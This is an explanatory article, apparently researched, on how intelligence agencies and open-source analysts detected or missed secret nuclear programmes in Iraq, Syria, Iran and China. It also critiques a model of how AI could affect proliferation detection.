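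Even the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that it was seeking uranium from Niger. These reports came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had access to the documents for months before checking them, while the IAEA recognised them as forgeries as soon as it saw them.

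### The engineer called Curveball

Almost all the evidence for mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but would not let American officers interview him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed the reports without trying to check whether he was reliable.

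An American who did meet him briefly in 2000 noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories took, but analysts suggested the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the images. In 2002 a second foreign service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but it also thought much of his information was true.

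Three other sources, with one report each, appeared to confirm Curveball's story. The Pentagon had already warned that one of them was a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report. Another retracted his account after the invasion. CIA officers raised doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council in February 2003, though they and their superiors disagree about who was told what. Nobody warned Powell, who used the claims in his speech.

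Powell also played an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to "remove" references to nerve agents, and presented it as proof of obstruction. An American military study described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* found this interpretation wrong, and treats the incident as an attempt to cooperate that backfired because of Saddam's record.

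### Assumptions and politics

British analysts made a similar mistake. A 2004 review led by Lord Butler found that they had tended towards worst-case estimates, "not always declared as such", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*. The inquiry blamed an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had kept some weapons and could hide its activities from inspectors. This belief persisted after inspectors had found nothing significant before the invasion, and even after Iraq was occupied. The inquiry also found that the government's public statements had conveyed more certainty than the intelligence assessments.

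The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed American assessments. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, a chapter by a historian of American policy, objects that the American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 did not examine how politicians had used intelligence. The chapter also argues that governments since 1991 had treated Saddam as a leading enemy and would not consider that inspections might have worked. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged the unclassified American assessments fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate, which was written as war approached.

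Politics cannot explain all the errors, because Curveball's reports had begun to change the biological weapons assessments in 2000. But the commission's own evidence casts some doubt on its conclusion about political pressure. A Department of Energy analyst denied any pressure, yet told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not restarting its nuclear programme.

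### What an empty search is worth

A CIA memorandum to a senior official said of the mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". UNSCOM was the UN commission that had inspected Iraq's biological, chemical and missile sites. The inference was correct if the factories existed, but the failed searches also made it less likely that they did, which the memorandum did not mention.

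The more likely a search was to find weapons if they existed, the more an empty result should lower an analyst's confidence that they exist. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a factory exists, and a search has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should be only 62 per cent sure, and if a second, independent search also finds nothing, 39 per cent. If the search had no chance of finding the factory, the analyst should stay at 80 per cent. An empty search should never make the analyst more certain that the factory exists, because finding the factory would have made the analyst more certain.

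In 1990 the absence of evidence for an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme meant little, because nobody was looking for calutrons and inspectors could not visit Tarmiya. By early 2003 it meant much more, because the IAEA had spent years dismantling the programme and had then returned to inspect again. Finding no evidence of the alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories meant less, because a few trucks could be anywhere in the country. Analysts could have decided in advance what would count against their theory, such as tubes that matched a known rocket or a wall across the route Curveball said the trucks used. Instead they explained both away as deception, so almost nothing Iraq did could have proved them wrong.

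The IAEA handled its uncertainty better. The IAEA (1997) said that it was still inspecting Iraqi sites capable of weapons work, even though it had no evidence of such work there. This allowed for the possibility that Iraq was hiding something without assuming that it was.

Reasonable suspicions can also be wrong. In 1992 Davis and Kay worried that Iraq still had a hidden centrifuge plant, because the materials it admitted importing were much more sophisticated than the machines it had handed over. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991. Acting on that suspicion in 1992 meant sending more inspectors, but in 2003 governments went to war over suspicions that were no better supported.

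## Syria's reactor and Iran's enrichment plants

Syria and Iran built secret nuclear plants while foreign satellites regularly photographed both countries. Syria disguised a reactor as an ordinary building, and Iran put its uranium enrichment plants underground. Foreign intelligence services found these sites before the plants began operating, but a picture of a roof or a tunnel entrance could not show what was inside.

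### A reactor in a box

Syria began building its reactor with North Korean help in about 2001, near Al Kibar, a town on the Euphrates in the eastern desert. The design resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and used natural uranium as fuel, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. As such a reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for weapons.

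*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a meeting with reporters on 24 April, describes how Syria disguised its reactor. The main reactor hall had the same distinctive outline as North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, so after building it the Syrians added thin outer walls and a light false roof to make it look like a plain box. It stood in a canyon, and a bank of earth blocked the view from the canyon floor.

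Cooling is hard to hide because a reactor gives off a lot of heat. The Syrians ran pipes up the canyon from the river to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent water from the tank through heat exchangers inside the building, and a second pipeline would have returned the hot water to the river, so the reactor needed no cooling tower. Satellite images also showed no large electricity supply or ventilation system. No power lines led away from the building, since the reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

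President Bashar al-Assad later cited the lack of protection as evidence that the site was not nuclear. He asked a Qatari newspaper whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns, in open desert "under the watch of satellites" (Associated Press, 2008). But Iraq had also left Tarmiya without air defences, so their absence in Syria proved little.

### What the photographs added

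American agencies learned in 2001 that North Korean nuclear organisations were working with senior Syrian officials. After rereading older reports, they concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they thought it was probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, and they found the building by searching satellite images.

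By then the outside of the building was finished. The analysts looked through older images, but the only good ones also showed the finished exterior. A clear picture from a few years earlier might have shown the reactor hall without its false walls. Archived images can expose a disguise only if a satellite happened to photograph the site before the disguise was built.

In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of handheld photographs of the inside and outside of the building at different stages of construction. The officials would not say where the pictures came from, but later press accounts said Israeli agents had copied them from a senior Syrian official's computer. The pictures showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and, in the floor above it, a grid of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged much like the grid at Yongbyon.

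Pictures of a reactor's interior could have come from another country, so the analysts had to connect them to this building. They checked every window, door and hole in the walls against the satellite images. One interior picture showed a crawl space leading to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, and the view from above showed the same duct coming out of the same window. Satellite images had contradicted Curveball's story about Iraq, but here they matched the interior pictures in details that a forger would have struggled to get right.

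The analysts also considered other uses for the building. An oil-fired power station would have needed fuel tanks and turbines, and a waterworks would have needed pipes leading out to fields or towns, but the analysts found none of these.

The officials separated their evidence from their inferences, and called this a lesson from earlier experience. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor. When it was destroyed, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They believed it was for weapons because they could think of no other use for the plutonium, but they had only low confidence in this because they had not found a reprocessing plant or any sign of work on a warhead. When reporters asked where the uranium fuel would come from, the officials had nothing they could share.

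American agencies found the reactor's location four or five years after construction began and established its purpose after about six. This was nearly too late, because the Syrians finished the pump house and pipeline in early August 2007. The officials thought the reactor could have started at any time after that, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

### Seven months of shared silence

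Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor building on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. Syria, Israel and the United States kept quiet about the reactor. Syria had broken its safeguards agreement, and the Americans feared that public confirmation would push Syria into retaliating against Israel. The White House told 22 members of Congress that autumn and kept the evidence from everyone else until April 2008.

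People outside government therefore learned about the site only because someone had bombed it, and they could not tell what it was. *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a post on the nuclear proliferation blog Arms Control Wonk, still calls the building the "Box on the Euphrates" and has the comment "Well, finally, some evidence" on reports of the interior photographs.

The Syrians meanwhile worked at night or under tarpaulins to remove what was left of the building. They blew up the remains on 10 October, covered the hole with earth and put a metal shed on top. The demolition briefly helped the Americans, because it stripped away the light outer structure and exposed heavy concrete rooms that matched the photographs.

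### What inspectors found in 2008 and in 2026

IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008, nine months after the bombing. They found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs. That explanation was weak because the uranium in munitions is normally depleted, meaning it contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria then refused requests for further access.

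In 2010 the IAEA said that the building and its supply of cooling water were similar to those at reactor sites, but that it could not rule out a non-nuclear use (IAEA (2010)). In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In a June resolution, the agency's governing board endorsed this finding and complained that Syria had refused to discuss the site in substance (IAEA (2011)).

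The investigation made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew him, Assad let inspectors take samples, which contained uranium. The new Syrian government promised the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025 (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In a letter of 17 July 2026, the government reported a site the agency had not known about. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, visited in August. He said his team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

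Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reported that the hidden store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. The rods would have been roughly one full load for a reactor the size of Yongbyon's. Uranium is so dense that all 73 tonnes would form a cube less than 1.6 metres high, so no satellite could have found the store inside a building.

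At Al Kibar, an excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The agency also confirmed that Syria had made the fuel at home, and it linked three other locations to the reactor. One of these was for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The Americans had lacked evidence of fuel production and reprocessing in 2008, when they gave the weapons explanation low confidence. Syria had these parts of the programme or was planning them, but nobody outside the country had found them.

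This makes a weapons purpose much more likely, though Grossi said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". The board closed the case unanimously on 9 September 2026 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*). American agencies recognised the reactor about six years after construction began, but inspectors could account for its fuel only after 25 years and a change of government.

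### Natanz, Fordow and the archive

Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985 and soon bought designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, south of Tehran. By several accounts, American intelligence was already watching it. Researchers in Washington then bought satellite images and concluded that the site was an enrichment plant.

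Timing helped the researchers, because the images showed Iran's two huge below-ground halls before workers buried them under concrete and earth. Anyone who first looked a few years later would have seen only ordinary buildings and a large area of disturbed ground. The public learned of Natanz about two years after construction started, but 17 years after the centrifuge work began.

Iran said it had broken no rule at Natanz, because its agreement required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That argument was weaker for Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges without telling the IAEA. Iran delayed the inspectors' sampling there for months while it refurbished the building. The samples still contained traces of enriched uranium that Iran had not declared.

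Iran built its next plant, Fordow, in tunnels inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the location. Their intelligence services had known about the tunnels for years. American officials said that a tunnel in its early stages could have many uses, and that they had waited until the construction could only be for centrifuges. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

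How long Fordow stayed hidden from the public depends on when construction began. Iran said it started building the plant in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA bought old commercial satellite images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The public learned of the plant two years after Iran's stated start date, but as many as seven years after the first construction shown in the images.

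Iran's nuclear archive helped to explain the earlier digging at Fordow. On the night of 31 January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files about Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on television that April. The documents describe a programme called Amad, which aimed to build a small number of warheads. Iran stopped the programme in its original form in 2003. The documents also show that Amad's managers had intended Fordow to produce weapons-grade uranium.

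Iran called the archive a fabrication, and Israel chose what to publish. But the archive's main claim was already public. American intelligence agencies had published their conclusion in December 2007 that Iran had stopped a secret weapons programme in 2003, and the officials who briefed reporters on Syria repeated it in April 2008. The IAEA had published a detailed account of the weapons work in 2011. The archive added names, plans and places. In 2020 inspectors took samples at two sites identified with the archive's help, and found traces of processed uranium at both.

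In each Iranian case, therefore, at least one intelligence service knew before the public did. The public learned of the Amad programme roughly eight years after it began, and saw its documents a decade after that.

### Losing track after June 2025

For years after 2003, the IAEA kept a detailed account of Iran's declared nuclear material. Its inspectors weighed and sampled the uranium, sealed containers and checked camera recordings. Each new count relied on the previous one. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". A gap in it is hard to repair because returning inspectors cannot tell from the remaining material how much has gone elsewhere. The agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after 2021, when Iran ended inspectors' access to the workshops.

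Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be running. The IAEA estimates that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms, so this would be enough for ten weapons after further enrichment.

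Most of that enrichment is already done. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 60 per cent means removing all but about 5 of the other 993, and reaching 90 per cent, the usual weapons grade, means removing only about 4 more. A plant for the remaining enrichment could therefore be much smaller than Natanz. The stock, without its containers, weighs less than a small car.

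Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the stock is. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). As of November 2026, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

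Iran and its critics disagree about who is responsible for the halt in inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's representative at the IAEA, blamed the American and Israeli attacks. Both sides have a point, since the bombing ended the inspections but Iran has since had well over a year to let them resume.

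The IAEA is also worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets. Inspectors have known the plant's purpose from the start but not its exact location, whereas American analysts knew the location of the Al Kibar building for a year or two without knowing what it was for.

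Satellites have continued to photograph another site, a mountain about a mile south of Natanz. In 2020, after sabotage wrecked the centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, Iran said it would build a new one in the mountains there. Grossi said in April 2025 that when Iranian officials were asked about the tunnels, they told the agency it was none of its business. Commercial images from the months after the June 2025 strikes showed larger heaps of excavated rock, a new security wall and a reinforced tunnel entrance. Analysts can use the rock to estimate the size of the underground space, but they cannot tell whether it will hold an assembly hall, an enrichment plant or stored uranium. Governments and companies can also limit which images go on sale.

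### Would AI help the hiders or the searchers?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how AI might change this contest. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could replace some of the specialists a secret programme needs and make its facilities smaller or less conspicuous. It could also help observers search satellite images and spot suspicious purchases in trade data. They expect AI's help to secret programmes to grow smoothly, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. They expect detection to improve in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

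The model gives each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 points and can rise to 120, a limit that stands for physical constraints such as the need for material. Detection starts at 50. If G is the concealment score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a new programme is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4G))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 55 per cent. However far concealment gets ahead, the chance never falls below 10 per cent.

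Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret weapons programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years. They compare three speeds of progress in concealment, with doubling times of about three years, about two years, and seven months. With ordinary progress, detection gains 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. With a large investment programme, or "moonshot", it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years, and the chance of detection also responds more sharply to the gap between detection and concealment. In some runs, once concealment is far enough ahead, more states try for a bomb, at up to four times the usual rate. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

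| Doubling time of concealment | Ordinary detection | Large investment | Ordinary detection, more states try | Large investment, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| About 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progress is slow or moderate. If progress is very fast, they think governments would gain more by controlling the technology, for instance through export controls, or by reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

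The second conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Faster AI raises the concealment score in the model, but the detection score rises by the same fixed steps whether AI doubles in seven months or in three years. Even with the large investment, detection stops at 82 points while concealment climbs towards 120, so detection inevitably ends up 38 points behind. If faster AI also sped up detection, the bottom row of the table could look quite different. Allison and Herzog describe AI tools for detection, but their simulations cannot show which side AI will help more, because the answer is built into the model.

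The starting point is also hard to reconcile with the cases. If concealment starts 30 points behind, the formula gives a new programme about one chance in 180,000 of escaping detection. Allison and Herzog say they chose the curve to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions, which would mean missing one in ten. They support their rate of attempts partly by counting programmes that outsiders discovered after 1991, including Al Kibar and Natanz, so the true rate may be higher.

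One of their tests of the model contradicts its equation. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in the equation, the chance of escaping detection is proportional to one minus that minimum, which would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, a reduction of about 6 per cent.

Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way of organising the argument, not a forecast, and that it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. In the model, whether observers detect a programme depends on the balance of scores when the programme begins. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how long detection takes, or to represent a case like Al Kibar, where American agencies knew for years that something was going on before they knew what it was.

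## China's missile silos, found by outside researchers

In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three huge fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. A silo is a deep shaft that holds a missile ready for launch. China had about 20 silos in service at the time and kept most of its long-range missiles on trucks. The public learned of each field within 15 months of the start of construction, whereas Syria's reactor had stayed out of the news for more than six years. The researchers could count the construction sites but could not tell how many missiles or warheads China planned to put there.

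### The pattern from Jilantai

The search began when Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals, matched features in a short Chinese state television film of a military exercise to satellite images. This led him to a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, according to *Eyes in the Sky* by his colleague Korda (2026). Chinese engineers were building new types of silo there. They covered the first few with garage-like buildings, and later ones with inflatable domes of the kind that cover tennis courts in winter. Early in 2021, the Federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* counted at least 16 silos under construction.

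That April, Admiral Charles Richard, head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear weapons, warned Congress of a "breathtaking expansion" that included silo-based missiles. According to the Omaha World-Herald, the warning prompted Kristensen and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute in California, to start separate searches of the Chinese countryside.

Decker Eveleth, a college student working with Lewis, found the first field near Yumen in Gansu province after weeks of studying images. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) describe 120 shelters like those at Jilantai, spaced about 3 kilometres apart across some 1,800 square kilometres. Trenches, presumably for cables, linked groups of ten silos to what may be launch control centres.

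Matt Korda then searched outwards from Yumen for the same domes and found another grid near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, about 380 kilometres to the north-west. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported domes over 14 sites and cleared ground at 19 more, and projected from the grid's outline that it would hold about 110 silos.

Rod Lee, of a US Air Force research institute, identified the third field, near Ordos, from free European satellite images. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, he counted 29 probable sites. He expected at least 30 to 36, because he assumed that Chinese missile units would keep deploying launchers in groups of 6 or 12.

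| Field | Work began | Made public | Sites seen at first | First projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 120 | 120 |
| Hami | March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 33 | about 110 |
| Ordos | By mid-May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 29 | at least 30–36 |

Korda now gives a total of 320 silos for the three fields. If the projections for Yumen and Hami were right, about 90 of those are at Ordos, far above Lee's minimum.

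The time from groundbreaking to publication fell from 15 months to about five and then three, largely because the searchers knew what to look for. They still made mistakes. Lewis and Eveleth at first told people that work at Yumen had started after February 2021, then checked older images and found they had missed almost a year of construction.

### What Washington already knew

American agencies probably knew about Yumen, and perhaps Hami, before the public did. Kristensen and other analysts think Richard had these sites in mind when he testified in April 2021. If so, the agencies took at most 13 months to find Yumen. After the Hami report, Strategic Command wrote on Twitter that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). Strategic Command thus confirmed the finding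 but didn't say when the government had discovered the silos. At Ordos, the agencies may have been only slightly ahead of outside researchers, since Pentagon officials told The Washington Times (2021) in August that American agencies had identified a third field within the past several weeks.

Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg (2021), in *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China’s missile program*, suggest that the US government kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid public pressure for a confrontation with China. Once outside researchers had published their findings, officials could confirm the sites without revealing what US satellites can do. Richard seemed pleased that outsiders were searching. According to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*, he said of the searches, "I usually have to pay someone to do that," and urged the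 researchers to keep looking.

### What the domes hid

The domes kept out sandstorms and the winter cold, which can crack fresh concrete, and they hid the details of the silos from satellites. A radar satellite image of one dome at Yumen, taken in July 2021, showed the frame of its airlock and signs of activity in the middle, but little else.

The domes also made the silos much easier to find. Each pixel in the images that exposed Yumen covered a square of ground 3 metres across. A shaft 6 metres wide, like one analysts had seen at Jilantai, would fill about three pixels. A standard dome covered about 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels. There were hundreds of these identical white shapes in a regular grid, which made them hard to mistake for anything natural.

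The suspected silos could still have been something else. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation, and some Chinese media said the sites were wind farms. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* mentions another site with a roughly similar layout that turned out, in sharper images, to be wind turbines. There were also turbines in the desert around Yumen. James Lewis, an analyst at the defence company L3Harris, told SpaceNews that they were presumably there to power the silos.

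The builders settled the question by removing the shelters. By autumn 2021 they had taken down more than 40, including at least 29 at Yumen, and the images showed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, along with access roads with wide turns for long vehicles. At Jilantai, where work was further along, a satellite had photographed what appeared to be a crew loading a missile.

### Searching a desert from orbit

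High-resolution satellite images are little use for searching a desert because they cover so little ground. Lewis and Eveleth say that each one covers about 78 square kilometres, so they would have needed at least 24 for the Yumen field and more than 21,000 for Xinjiang. They instead used images from the American company Planet, whose satellites photograph most of the world's land nearly every day in less detail. They searched these images for suspicious shapes and then asked for close-ups.

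This method is also cheaper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering Xinjiang once would cost about $25 million. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 images are free, but their resolution is 10 metres at best. That was enough for Lee, because a round dome at Ordos still filled about 47 pixels.

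Satellite images have become sharper since around 2010. Korda says the best affordable ones then had a resolution of about one metre, enough to spot an aircraft but not to identify its type. Several companies now offer images with a resolution of 25 centimetres or better.

Clouds and darkness block ordinary cameras but not radar. A synthetic aperture radar satellite sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into one detailed picture. If it later repeats the same path, software can compare the two sets of echoes point by point. The echoes nearly match unless something, such as a heavy truck, has disturbed the ground, so fresh tracks can show up even when a photograph shows only an empty road. James Lewis examined a year of free radar images of the Yumen area and saw the roads between the silos appear as dark lines.

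Software can do much of this comparison, and AI has made it faster. Analysts can also narrow the area they search. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* measured the slope, land cover, depth of bedrock and distance to railways at the three known fields to predict where another might be. Both this approach and searching for domes find only what resembles earlier finds, so a fourth field in different terrain and under different covers could escape both.

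### When the images stopped

Outside researchers depend on satellite companies that can stop selling to them. Since 1992, American satellite operators have needed a licence that lets the government block the release of images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the one commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In the 2026 war with Iran, the government only had to ask companies to restrict images, because it is their biggest customer, according to *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026).

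In early March, about a week into the Iran war, Planet began delaying new satellite images of the Gulf by four days. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) then reported that the delay had been extended to two weeks. On 4 April, at the government's request, the company indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region, including those taken since about 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions. Its competitor Vantor also restricted access but denied that the government had asked it to, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

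American officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to aim at their forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the centre where Eveleth had worked, accepted this as a reason to delay the images but not to withhold them indefinitely, since a two-week-old image is little help in hitting a moving target. He suspected embarrassment played a part. Journalists had used satellite images to show that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing about 175 people.

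Despite the restrictions, Iran still had satellite images of its own, and the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying more. The *Washington Post* used Iran's images to investigate damage to American bases. Its reporters checked them against older Planet images and blurrier European ones, and identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

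Planet kept taking pictures during the hold, and in July it reopened access to about 250,000 of them (Кенер, 2026, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*). But by November it was limiting Middle East images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon (Euronews, 2026, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*). A committee of the House of Representatives has asked for a plan to regulate the industry more closely. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports warnings that this would mainly help Chinese competitors.

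A hold of a few months harms the search for a secret construction project less than it harms reporting on an air strike, because a silo field takes years to build and researchers can go back through the archive once it reopens. But they would lose the chance to raise the alarm while a government could still act on it.

Fake images are a newer problem. In July 2026 Google paused a feature that added AI-generated pictures to its satellite images, after journalists and open-source analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). A silo field would be harder to fake than a single fire, because several companies photograph the same ground on different days.

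### Counting holes and counting warheads

The images showed where China was building hundreds of silos and how fast, but not how many missiles it would put in them. In July 2021 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Chinese long-range missiles could carry about 185 warheads. That number would barely change if most of the 230 new silos at Yumen and Hami stayed empty, but it would rise to 415 if every silo held a missile with one warhead, and to 875 if each of those missiles carried three.

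Jeffrey Lewis thought many of the silos would be empty. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack all the shelters to be sure of destroying the missiles. The tight grid at Yumen resembled that plan, and China had built fake silos before. Lewis also pointed out that nobody had tried to camouflage the field. On this reading, China wanted outsiders to see the silos and kept secret only which ones were loaded. Christopher Yeaw, then at a University of Nebraska institute that works for Strategic Command, expected China to fill most or all of the silos.

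So far the outcome seems to fall between the two predictions. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, about a third of the total. It identified the missiles as the DF-31 type, although Lewis and Eveleth had thought the newer DF-41 more likely. It estimated China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated about 600 earlier that year.

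These two estimates are not fully independent, because the federation also reads what the Pentagon publishes. But its methods have passed one good test. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads, just as the government declassified the real figure of 5,113. The estimates for China can't be checked this way, because China has never published a figure.

Satellite photographs also can't show whether a loaded silo would work when needed. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that corruption had weakened China's missile force and that some silo lids might not work properly, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles* recounts.

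### From tunnels to 3,000 warheads

Ten years before the silo discoveries, open-source research produced a badly wrong estimate of China's arsenal. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, and his students spent several years collecting Chinese articles, videos and satellite images of the tunnels where China hides its mobile missiles. Chinese media had reported that the tunnels were about 5,000 kilometres long. In 2011 Karber suggested that a network that large could mean China had as many as 3,000 warheads, when most estimates were in the low hundreds.

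The tunnels were real, but their length was weak evidence of the number of warheads. A country with few missiles has more reason to dig, because it needs every one of them to survive an attack, and more tunnels give an attacker more places to search.

Kristensen replied that China had never made enough nuclear material for 3,000 warheads. At about 4 kilograms of plutonium each, they would need 12 tonnes, and independent experts thought China had produced about 2 tonnes, enough for roughly 500. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the high warhead numbers to anonymous Chinese web posts that had copied one another since the 1990s. A reader who did not check would have taken the posts for independent confirmations. Even after China's recent build-up, the Pentagon's estimate is about a fifth of Karber's figure.

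### A possible test in 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of hiding a nuclear test, something much smaller than a silo field. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had carried out the test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it. China denied the accusation. Washington had an interest in making it, since New START had expired the day before and President Trump had called for new American nuclear tests a few months earlier.

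Yeaw, by then also at the State Department, later gave some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, more than 700 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nor, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75, which Yeaw said was almost certainly an explosion. The organisation that runs the nuclear test ban treaty's global monitoring network said the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from these data alone. Its network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

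A rough calculation shows why the tremor is so hard to interpret. A common formula for explosions in hard rock relates the magnitude m to the yield Y in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

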